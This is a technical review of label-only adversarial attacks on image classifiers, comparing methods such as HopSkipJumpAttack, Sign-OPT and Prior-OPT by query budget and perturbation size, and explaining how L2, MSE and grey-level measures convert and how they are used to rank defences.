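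Smoothness also seems to matter less in practice than in the proofs. Besides several defended networks, Chen and colleagues attacked a model that turned every pixel fully black or white and then classified the image with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Such a model has no useful gradient. On the harder of two versions, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000.

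### Distances at a fixed number of queries

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and started both attacks from the same images. These are the median L2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| ImageNet | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
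| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, and the same holds for the targeted versions. It does this in very few iterations. In each one, the binary search takes about 26 queries for an image of this size and the probes take most of the rest, so 1,000 queries allow about five iterations and 20,000 allow about 40.

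On handwritten digits, HopSkipJumpAttack reached small distances sooner, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries. Its median untargeted distance was 2.46 against 6.14 at 1,000 queries, but 1.48 against 1.50 at 20,000. The experiment stopped at 25,000 queries per image, far short of the 1.2 million that Brendel and colleagues used, so it cannot show whether the gap on ImageNet would also close.

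Reza and colleagues later ran HopSkipJumpAttack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. At the same three budgets, their untargeted medians were 13.42, 3.76 and 1.79, and the last is more than twice the original figure. Their targeted medians were 64.27, 34.58 and 7.99, all somewhat lower than the original figures. The same attack on the same type of network can evidently give medians that differ by a factor of two, perhaps because of the choice of images or how the network was trained. The ratio between two attacks' medians is therefore more trustworthy when both come from the same experiment than when they come from different papers.

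Chen and colleagues also compared their results with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients. On CIFAR-10, the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack reached an average distance of 0.33, and the targeted HopSkipJumpAttack reached a similar distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.96, while the targeted HopSkipJumpAttack was still at 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Only the untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack, which has an easier task, matched the 0.96.

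They nonetheless describe targeted ImageNet examples as good enough to pass for the original after 10,000 to 20,000 queries. As with the Clarifai pictures, they did not test this with viewers.

The estimator is still used, although the attack is no longer the most efficient. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) averages probes with weights of +1 and −1. Liu and colleagues consider the main drawback of this approach to be the large number of queries that such estimates need.

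### Why targeted attacks cost more

On ImageNet at 20,000 queries, the targeted HopSkipJumpAttack produced images 13 times as far from the originals as the untargeted version did. Much of this gap arises because a targeted attack must produce one specific label out of the 999 wrong ones. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is a fairly clean way to check this, because their images are the same size but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. On ResNets at 20,000 queries, the targeted distance was 1.6 times the untargeted one on CIFAR-10 (0.21 against 0.13) and nearly five times on CIFAR-100 (0.29 against 0.06).

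The starting image adds to the number of queries an attack needs. Chen and colleagues start a targeted attack from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and warn that this may trap the attack in a poor local minimum. Reza and colleagues instead tried 50 such photographs and kept the one whose boundary point was closest to the original. This reduced the starting distance, which had been about 85, by more than 30 and took about 110 extra queries.

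The shape of the boundary may also affect how hard an attack is. Reza and colleagues plotted slices through the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The untargeted boundaries were nearly flat, while the targeted ones curved strongly around a narrow adversarial region. In a narrow region, a long step easily comes out on the other side, so HopSkipJumpAttack has to halve it and makes less progress. Sun measured 50 pairs of images and also found more curvature for targeted attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But networks trained to resist attacks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, and Sun found that their boundaries are flatter, so curvature alone cannot explain how hard an attack is.

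## How do newer attacks find smaller perturbations with fewer queries?

HopSkipJumpAttack improves a point on the boundary, while ray-search attacks improve a direction. The attacker picks a direction θ and follows a straight line (a ray) from the original image until the label changes. The distance to that point depends only on the direction:

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ is adversarial

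If the ray never reaches an adversarial image, f(θ) is infinite. The nearest adversarial image lies in the direction with the smallest f(θ), so the attacker tries to minimise f. This is easier than working with labels directly, because f usually changes gradually as the direction changes. But computing each value of f requires a binary search.

### Estimating slopes with single queries

In the plane example, the boundary lies where the first coordinate is 1, so the distance to it along a direction (θ₁, θ₂) is ‖θ‖/θ₁ if θ₁ is positive. The boundary point (1, 2) lies in the direction θ = (0.447, 0.894), at distance 2.236.

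OPT, the earliest of these attacks, turns the ray slightly, runs a new binary search and divides the change in distance to the boundary by the size of the turn. Its successor, Sign-OPT, uses one query to check only whether the distance grew or shrank. It turns the ray and tests the point at the old distance. If that point is adversarial, the boundary is closer along the new ray.

- Adding (0.1, 0) to θ moves the test point to (1.17, 1.91). This is adversarial, so the distance shrank and the sign is −1.
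- Adding (0, 0.1) moves it to (0.92, 2.04). This is not adversarial, so the distance grew and the sign is +1.
- Multiplying each change by its sign and adding them up gives, apart from scale, v = (−1, 1). The attack subtracts a multiple of v from θ. With a step of 0.5, the new direction is (0.947, 0.394), and the distance along it is 1.08.

The true gradient of f at the starting direction is (−4, 2), about 18 degrees from v. OPT's binary searches would estimate it as (−3.2, 2.0), only 6 degrees off, but would take many times as many queries.

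Sign-OPT typically uses 200 random directions for each gradient estimate. A theorem in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* implies that the expected cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is about 0.03 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The formula for HopSkipJumpAttack gives the same figure for 200 probes, so Sign-OPT's change of objective does not by itself make a query more informative.

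In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues compare two directions by testing both at the same distance, without finding the exact distance to the boundary in either. If only one of them changes the label, the boundary is closer in that direction. This takes four queries per pair on average, though the attack minimises the L∞ norm rather than the L2 norm.

Like HopSkipJumpAttack, all these methods assume that the classifier always gives the same image the same label.

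### Adding directions from a substitute model

Prior-OPT, the 2025 attack introduced in the same paper as the theorem, adds directions from substitute models to the random ones. One estimate works as follows:

1. Follow the current ray on the substitute until it crosses the substitute's boundary, and compute the gradient of the substitute's margin there. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the substitute's own distance function, and computing it takes no queries to the target.
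2. Draw random directions, and adjust them so that they are at right angles to one another and to the substitute's direction.
3. Use one query per random direction to find its sign, and combine them into a single direction, as Sign-OPT does.
4. Use binary searches on the target to measure the slope of f along the substitute's direction and along the combined one. Weight each direction by its slope.

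The last step protects the attack from a poor substitute. If the substitute's direction is useless, the slope along it is close to zero, so the attack gives that direction almost no weight.

Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, measures only the sign along the substitute's direction, so that direction gets no more weight than one random direction. On a 32 by 32 image with 200 directions, even a perfect substitute direction would produce an estimate with a cosine of only 0.07 to the true gradient, compared with about 0.20 for plain Sign-OPT.

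In theory, Prior-OPT gains accuracy even when the substitute's direction is barely better than random. But its extra binary searches use queries, and a mismatched substitute may not help enough to justify them. In one test, the target was a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches, and the only substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT had a smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT, 22.7 against 25.3, but after 10,000 it had a larger one, 5.20 against 4.57. Adding a transformer as a second substitute reduced Prior-OPT's distance to 3.61. Liu and colleagues also name a mismatch between convolutional networks and transformers as a weakness of substitute-based attacks.

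The random directions are still necessary. In a targeted attack on another transformer, a version that used only ResNet-50's direction had a mean distance of 53.4 at 2,000 queries and had not improved by 20,000. Sign-OPT, which uses no substitute model, reached 13.2.

An attacker can also run a gradient attack on the substitute and start the ray search in the direction it finds. With ResNet-50 as the substitute for the similar ResNet-101, this cut Prior-OPT's mean distance after 1,000 queries from 18.4 to 4.9. By 10,000 queries the difference had almost disappeared (2.16 against 2.11), so a good starting direction mainly helps attackers with few queries.

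### Adding momentum

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, changed how the attack uses its estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector m that accumulates earlier steps and starts out equal to θ. One update is:

θ̃ = (1 − α) · θ + α · m

θₙₑw = θ̃ − (1/L) · g₁

mₙₑw = m − (ζ/α) · g₂

The first line computes θ̃, a look-ahead point that lies a fraction α of the way from the current direction towards m. The attack then estimates the gradient at θ̃. It combines signs as Sign-OPT does and measures the slope along the resulting direction to get g₁. The constants L and ζ set the step sizes.

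The other estimate, g₂, is g₁ multiplied by a constant of about 1,200. Since 200 random directions capture very little of a gradient in 150,528 dimensions, g₁ is on average far too short, and the constant makes the average equal to the true gradient. A single g₂ is still very inaccurate, but m combines many of them, each from new random directions, so their errors partly cancel.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version, the gap to the best distance shrinks at a rate of 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes f is smooth and convex. Convexity means that the value halfway between two points is never above the average of their values, but f is not convex even in the plane with the flat boundary. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 3) have distances of 1 and 1.414, which average 1.207, but the vector halfway between them, (2, 1.5), has a distance of 1.25.

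The evidence for momentum therefore comes from experiments, and the results are mixed. In untargeted attacks on Swin, another vision transformer, ARS-OPT reached a mean distance of 7.21 after 10,000 queries, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4, a convolutional network, ARS-OPT did slightly worse, with 9.30 compared with 8.79 for Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT did better on both networks. Xu and colleagues also combined momentum with directions from substitutes in an attack called PARS-OPT.

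### Searching along a semicircle

Geometric attacks make assumptions about the shape of the boundary. GeoDA treats the boundary near the image as a flat surface and estimates which way that surface faces. SurFree tries one direction after another without estimating a gradient, and uses geometry to decide how far to go in each.

Both attacks make fast early progress and then fall behind. On Swin, GeoDA's mean distance after 2,000 untargeted queries was 36.9, compared with 45.9 for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 10,000 queries, GeoDA's was 19.1 and HopSkipJumpAttack's was 10.6. One likely reason is that treating the decision boundary as flat is accurate enough to make large improvements but too crude to make small ones.

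CGBA, by Reza and colleagues, searches along a curve. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary much as HopSkipJumpAttack does, then takes the plane containing this direction and the segment from the original image to the current boundary point. In that plane, it draws a semicircle with the segment as its diameter and runs a binary search along the arc.

In the plane, the diameter runs from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The arc starts at (1, 2), passes through the adversarial region at (1.5, 0.5) and crosses the boundary again at (1, 0), the nearest adversarial point. One search therefore reduces the distance from 2.24 to 1, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack's first iteration reached 1.18.

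This works because a semicircle contains every point where lines to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the nearest boundary point in the slice is one of these points. A point on the arc at an angle ψ from the old direction is at cos ψ times the old distance, so the distance never grows. With real images, the estimated perpendicular is inaccurate and the slice seldom contains the nearest adversarial image, so the attack has to repeat the search in new slices.

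A narrow, strongly curved adversarial region is harder to search because the arc may leave it almost immediately. The next boundary point is then hardly closer to the original image than the last. CGBA-H, a variant for targeted attacks, therefore starts with wide turns and halves the angle until it finds an adversarial point.

### Searching fewer dimensions

Attackers can also search fewer dimensions, for example by drawing random numbers on a coarse grid and enlarging the result to the size of the image. A grid of 56 by 56 colour pixels has 9,408 values, a sixteenth of the 150,528 in a 224 by 224 image.

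The formula for HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate gives an expected cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.02 for 100 probes in 9,408 dimensions. But this cosine is measured against only the part of the gradient inside the smaller space. If the gradient were spread evenly over all dimensions, that part would have a quarter of the gradient's length, and the overall cosine would be 0.02 again. The method saves queries only if more than an even share of the gradient lies in low frequencies, meaning patterns that vary slowly across the image. If half of the gradient's squared length lay there, the overall cosine would be almost 0.06.

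The experiments suggest that gradients do have this property. QEBA is essentially HopSkipJumpAttack with its probes confined to a smaller space. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this restriction reduced the mean untargeted distance after 10,000 queries from 11.65 to 3.66 on Inception-v4 and from 10.64 to 7.02 on Swin. Restricting ARS-OPT's random directions to 9,408 dimensions reduced its distance from 9.30 to 3.92 on Inception-v4 and from 7.21 to 3.99 on Swin.

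The restriction can also make an attack slightly worse. When Xu and colleagues restricted the random directions of PARS-OPT with two substitutes, its result on Inception-v4 worsened from 3.05 to 3.45.

Low-frequency noise changes neighbouring pixels together, which produces soft blotches instead of fine grain. The Biased Boundary Attack, by Brunner and colleagues, gets this effect with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics programmers use for clouds and terrain.

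### Searching a compressed image

The 2026 attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* combines the semicircular search with a learned compression. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers (its code) and a decoder G turns the code back into an image. The attack runs CGBA's search on the code. Since the decoder loses fine detail, the attack submits the original image plus the difference between two decoded images:

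x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

Here z₀ is the code of the original image and z is the altered code. When z equals z₀, the result is exactly the original image, even if the decoder's output is blurry.

In a single attack, G(z₀) is fixed, so the search has no more dimensions than the code. The paper argues that using a difference also expands the search to as many as twice the dimensions of the code, but that bound applies when both decoded images can vary.

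The attack needs a suitable autoencoder, but one trained on ImageNet also worked against classifiers of places and faces. In targeted attacks, the autoencoder's code for the starting photograph sometimes does not produce the target label. The method then adjusts the code by minimising a classification loss with a gradient-based optimiser. An attacker who sees only labels would have to compute those gradients on a substitute model.

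### Distances after 10,000 queries

The table gives mean L2 distances on ImageNet photographs after 10,000 queries, with the untargeted result before the targeted one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in every column. The Inception-v4 results come from Xu and colleagues, the first ViT column from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, and the last two columns from *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The first two experiments used 1,000 images, and the third used 200 images or image pairs per network.

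| Attack | Inception-v4, 299 × 299 (2025) | ViT, 224 × 224 (2025) | ViT, 224 × 224 (2026) | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.65 / 32.95 | 5.64 / 14.15 | 4.61 / 10.72 | 4.66 / 21.63 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 / 27.53 | 4.57 / 13.87 | 4.30 / 64.98 | 4.72 / 69.56 |
| CGBA | – | – | 1.71 / 13.71 | 9.45 / 77.88 |
| CGBA-H | 4.10 / 20.00 | – | 1.83 / 12.85 | 10.21 / 50.43 |
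| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 3.12 / 21.44 | 3.61 / 17.12 | – | – |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 / 24.02 | – | – | – |
| ARS-OPT, low-frequency | 3.92 / 15.37 | – | – | – |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 3.05 / 17.23 | – | – | – |
| Latent Geometric Chords | – | – | 3.10 / 6.34 | 2.38 / 12.85 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. For example, Sign-OPT's targeted distance is 13.87 in one ViT column and 64.98 in the other. The median in the second experiment was 23.60, so a minority of very poor runs accounts for much of the gap. The table therefore doesn't show that Latent Geometric Chords beats Prior-OPT on ViT. The Inception-v4 images also have 268,203 pixel values instead of 150,528, which raises the norm for the same average change per pixel.

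The table leaves out the Biased Boundary Attack because the 2025 tests ran it without its low-frequency noise.

Within a column, the newer attacks need far fewer queries than HopSkipJumpAttack. On Inception-v4, low-frequency ARS-OPT reached an untargeted distance of 10.38 after 4,000 queries, which is smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's distance after 10,000. PARS-OPT with two substitutes reached 9.91 after 2,000 queries. On ResNet-50, Latent Geometric Chords reached 3.86 after 2,500 queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack reached 4.66 after 10,000.

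No attack finds the smallest perturbations in every setting. CGBA has the smallest untargeted distance on ViT but the second largest on ResNet-50. Between 5,000 and 10,000 queries on ViT, CGBA's distance fell from 2.96 to 1.71, while that of Latent Geometric Chords fell only from 3.89 to 3.10. The compressed code may limit how small the perturbations from Latent Geometric Chords can become.

### Targeted attacks

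Targeted distances are still several times larger than untargeted ones in most of the table, and the attacks rank differently. Prior-OPT has one of the smallest untargeted distances on Inception-v4, but several attacks that use no substitute models beat it in the targeted setting. After 20,000 queries there, Prior-OPT with two substitute models reached a distance of 17.98, while plain Sign-OPT reached 16.28 without any.

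A ray that reaches the target label on the attacked network may reach a different label on the substitute. Prior-OPT then has to use the substitute's gradient for that other label, which may be a poor guide. The binary searches that measure the gradient's value waste queries, and Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses fewer queries, overtakes Prior-OPT after about 5,000 queries.

Latent Geometric Chords has the smallest targeted distance in both of its columns. On ResNet-50, it reduces the distance about 1.7-fold relative to HopSkipJumpAttack. The paper's headline claim of a sixfold reduction is relative to CGBA, which had barely moved from its starting distance.

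In L∞ attacks that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, even finding a first direction that reaches the target label is hard. *GuidedRay* reports a test on ImageNet that took directions from the signs of the difference between the original image and a photograph of the target class. Only 10% of these directions ever reached the target label, and only 0.5% did when the photographs came from other classes. GuidedRay therefore generates varied candidates from target-class photographs and tests each with one query before refining any. An L2 ray search doesn't have this problem, because a ray aimed straight at a photograph of the target class always reaches that photograph.

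### Adversarially trained networks

Against networks trained on adversarially perturbed examples (adversarial training), Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT produced the smallest untargeted distances in their respective ImageNet comparisons. However, their substitute models were also adversarially trained, so these results assume an attacker who knows something about the defence and has a similar model.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* tests attacks on an adversarially trained ViT without a substitute model. Targeted attacks were much harder on this model than on the ordinary ViT. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's mean distance was 44.68, compared with 10.72 on the ordinary ViT. The mean distance for Latent Geometric Chords was 17.13, compared with 6.34.

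The untargeted medians do not agree on whether the defence helped:

| Median L2 distance after 10,000 untargeted queries | Ordinary ViT | Adversarially trained ViT |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.75 | 8.71 |
| CGBA | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 2.88 | 1.66 |

The two networks may differ in more than their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the defence. But the adversarially trained network appears more than twice as robust as the ordinary one when tested only with HopSkipJumpAttack, and less robust when tested only with Latent Geometric Chords.

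## What does an L2 value mean in pixels, and when can two values be compared?

Brendel and colleagues reported a score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, while Chen and colleagues reported a median distance of 0.84 for HopSkipJumpAttack on the same type of network. The first number is a mean squared error and the second is an L2 norm, so they can't be compared directly. To convert one into the other, a reader needs to know the scale of the pixel values and how many values each image has.

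### Three conventions

Most papers on decision-based attacks compute the L2 norm with pixel values from 0 to 1, while others keep the original scale of 0 to 255. For example, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) reports an average distance of 81 for a gradient attack on ResNet-50, which would be 0.32 on the 0 to 1 scale. A third convention is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values. Brendel and colleagues' score is based on MSE, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still uses it to measure distortion.

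Brendel and colleagues describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255, but their scores only make sense on a scale from 0 to 1. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which documents their software, supports this because it describes dividing every pixel value by the allowed range before computing the mean squared error. The results also fit the 0–1 scale, on which the Boundary Attack's CIFAR-10 score of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to an L2 norm of 0.13, the same as HopSkipJumpAttack's median on that dataset after 20,000 queries.

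For an image with N pixel values, the conversions are:

L2 (0–255) = 255 · L2 (0–1)

L2 (0–1) = √(N · MSE)

RMS change = 255 · L2 (0–1) / √N = 255 · √MSE

The last two formulas use the MSE on the 0–1 scale. The RMS (root-mean-square) change is the easiest of these numbers to interpret because it is measured in grey levels. If every pixel value moves up or down by 3 levels, the RMS change is 3.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An L2 distance of 0.84 is therefore an RMS change of 0.84 · 255 / 388, or 0.55 grey levels.

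| Perturbation | Image size | L2 (0–1) | L2 (0–255) | MSE (0–1) | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, 20,000 queries | 224 × 224 | 0.84 | 214 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.55 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, 1,000 queries | 32 × 32 | 0.559 | 143 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 |
| Boundary Attack, ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 0.12 | 31 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 |
| Every pixel one level brighter | 224 × 224 | 1.52 | 388 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

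The Boundary Attack's scores on Clarifai's models, mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², correspond to RMS changes of about 8 to 25 grey levels.

Chen and colleagues use the same conversion but round the result up, and they call the unit "bits per pixel" although it is grey levels. They describe the 0.559 in the table as below 3/255 per pixel on average, but individual pixel values could still have changed by 3 levels or more. Changing one value by 214 levels and leaving the rest alone also gives an L2 norm of 0.84.

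Some networks take inputs on other scales, such as −1 to 1 or −3 to 3. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) calls it a mistake to measure distances on these inputs, because it prevents a fair comparison. Every norm on a scale from −1 to 1 is double its value on a scale from 0 to 1. Some networks also rescale each colour channel by a different factor, so no single number converts the norm back. It is safer to measure the change in the original pixels.

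### Why resolution matters

The L2 norm grows with the number of pixels even if each pixel changes by the same amount. Brightening every pixel by one grey level gives a norm of 0.22 on a 32 by 32 colour image, 1.52 at 224 by 224 and 2.03 at 299 by 299. The norm of 0.84 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.55 grey levels on the ImageNet photograph, but by 3.9 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Converting L2 distances to RMS changes in grey levels can change the meaning of a comparison. After 20,000 untargeted queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median L2 distance was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet network appears more than six times as hard to fool. The corresponding RMS changes are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.60 grey levels. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021), which presents another decision-based attack, also attributes its larger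 ImageNet medians to the higher resolution. Resolution does not fully explain the gap between HopSkipJumpAttack's targeted medians of 10.95 and 0.21, which correspond to RMS changes of 7.2 and 1.0 grey levels.

When all images have the same size, the L2 norm and the RMS change differ only by a constant factor and rank attacks identically.

### What rounding does to small perturbations

Most attacks treat pixel values as continuous, so an attacker who saves the result as an ordinary image file has to round it to whole grey levels. If an attack moves every pixel value up or down by 0.4 levels, rounding to the nearest level restores the original image, but if it moves every value by 0.6 levels, rounding increases each change to a full level.

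*What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) calculates how rounding changes the size of a perturbation that points in a random direction. On average, rounding shrinks the perturbation if its mean squared change is below 0.08 on the 0–255 scale, an RMS change of about 0.28 grey levels. For much larger perturbations, rounding adds about 1/12 to the mean squared change.

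The Boundary Attack's RMS change of 0.08 on ResNet-50 is far below that threshold. If the changes followed a bell curve, one would have to be more than six standard deviations from zero to reach half a grey level, so rounding would almost certainly restore the original image exactly. Real perturbations are less even, so a few pixels might stay changed. HopSkipJumpAttack's RMS change is 0.55. Under the same bell-curve assumption, rounding would leave about 37% of the values changed and raise the RMS change to 0.62.

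Rounding can also stop a larger perturbation from working, because a minimal-norm attack usually ends just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance may restore the correct label. In one example from Bonnet and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 again recognised a street sign after rounding, even though the rounded perturbation still changed the image by an RMS of 7.16 grey levels.

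In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, rounding to the nearest level ruined the stronger gradient attacks on a ResNet-18. They recovered most of the lost success by using the network's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. An attacker who sees only labels can't do that, but Maho and colleagues got better results from black-box attacks by rounding at every iteration than by rounding once at the end. Carlini and Wagner had already dealt with the problem in 2016 by rounding their images, searching for single-pixel changes to repair any that stopped working, and counting only valid images as successes.

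Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences and found that 88% produced results that were not valid images. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the same gap between computed examples and images that a deployed system can accept.

Rounding matters to someone who must upload an image file, because a perturbation that rounding erases is useless to them. A researcher who runs the model can submit unrounded values, so for them the distance still gives some information about where the boundary lies.

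### Mean or median

Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 8.0 on five images. The median is 0.4, but the image at 8.0 raises the mean to 1.88, more than three times any of the other distances. The median would stay at 0.4 if the last distance were 0.6 or 80, so it describes a typical image but does not show how hard the hardest images are to attack.

Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, whereas Brendel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report medians. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* reports both. A mean from one paper can't be compared with a median from another, even if the images and scale are the same.

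Squaring distances does not change their order, so the square root of a median squared distance is, in practice, the median distance. This is why the Boundary Attack's scores can be converted into L2 norms. The same conversion does not work for means. The mean of the five squared distances is 12.9, and its square root, 3.59, is nearly twice the mean distance.

### Failed attacks and images that were already wrong

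Even an attack with no limit on distance can run out of queries before it finds an adversarial image. Evaluators can also set a maximum distance and count any larger perturbation as a failure. Carlini and colleagues accept this if the evaluators state the limit.

Some authors then average only the successes. Croce and Hein do this in one of their comparisons, and so does *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), on the grounds that "distortion makes no sense for a failure". That paper also reports the success rate, which readers need. If a weaker attack found the first four distances in the example but failed on the fifth image, its mean over successes would be 0.35 instead of 1.88, making it look much better than the attack that succeeded every time. Treating the failure as an infinite distance avoids this, and the median stays at 0.4.

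Evaluators must also decide what to do with images that the model mislabels without any attack. Chen and colleagues leave them out and calculate accuracy under attack as the original accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate. If a model labels 80% of images correctly and the attack fools it on half of those, the accuracy under attack is 40%. Evaluators can instead count the mislabelled images as having a distance of zero, but the median distance then depends on the model's ordinary accuracy as well as its robustness. Adding two such images to the five in the example lowers the median from 0.4 to 0.3.

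### Curves of success against distance

Plotting a curve avoids having to choose one number. For each distance, the curve shows the share of images that the attack fooled with a perturbation of that size or smaller. In the example, the curve reaches 20% at 0.2 and 80% at 0.5, then stays there until it jumps to 100% at 8.0, because one image was much harder to fool than the rest.

Curves of error against perturbation size matter most when they cross, because which network is more robust then depends on the size chosen. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images that small networks got wrong under attack. The limits in this table are on the L∞ norm, but Risse et al. also found crossings with the L2 norm.

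| Training method | 1 grey level | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training with a robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Maximum-margin training with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Maximum-margin training for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at a limit of one grey level and the worst at eight, so a paper that reported only one limit could make it look like either the strongest or the weakest of the four. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences reported only one. Their own curves may understate the share of vulnerable images, because attacks give only upper bounds on the smallest distance.

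*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2021) reduces the curve to a single score by averaging a model's accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to a maximum. The same score results from replacing every distance above the maximum with the maximum, taking the mean, and dividing by the maximum. For the five distances in the example, the score is 0.48 with a maximum of 1 and 0.235 with a maximum of 8, so two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same maximum.

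Maho and colleagues instead report the half-distortion, the RMS change at which accuracy falls to half its original value. This is in effect the median RMS change needed to fool the model, taken over the images it originally labelled correctly. They estimate it by fitting an exponential curve to their measurements, with an average R² of 99%. If the fit is good, the original accuracy and the half-distortion together reproduce the whole curve, but the half-distortion alone is not enough to find where two models' curves cross.

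For a decision-based attack, each curve also holds only for a particular number of queries. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore adds a second curve of accuracy against the number of queries. This curve can distinguish two defences that both end at zero accuracy if one takes ten times as many queries to break.

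## How are average norms used to rank defences?

To rank defences by average norm, an evaluator runs the same attacks on every model, records the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, and puts the model with the largest average first. The reasoning is that a model is harder to fool if the smallest successful change is larger, and that a person is more likely to notice a larger change. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, wrote that no attack on a robust network should be able to find an imperceptible perturbation, but they scored models by L2 norm and did not ask viewers whether they could see the perturbations.

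The reasoning also assumes that the model should keep its original label, which is no longer true once the perturbation is large enough to change what the picture shows. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives two examples from a robust ResNet-50. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.12 turns a ship into something a viewer might at first take for a car, while one of 1.2 leaves a horse clearly recognisable. A model that still labelled the image "ship" when everyone saw a car would score higher for what is arguably a mistake.

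### Defensive distillation

A classifier usually turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Defensive distillation first divides every score by a constant T, the temperature. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, and runs the second network with T set to 1.

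Suppose T is 100 and a network with two labels produces scores of 300 and 0. During training, the scores are divided by T, so softmax receives 3 and 0 and returns 95% and 5%. In use, softmax receives 300 and 0, and the second probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The network's error is then zero and stays zero when the attacker changes a pixel slightly, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. Brendel and colleagues report that distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when Carlini and Wagner attacked the scores instead of the probabilities.

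The temperature doesn't affect the label, because dividing all the class scores by the same number doesn't change which one is highest. A label-only attack therefore shows whether the training itself moved the boundary. The first two rows of this table give the median squared L2 norm per pixel value, and the last two give converted versions of the Boundary Attack's scores.

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
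|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Boundary Attack, L2 norm (0–1) | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Boundary Attack, RMS change | 15.3 | 16.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

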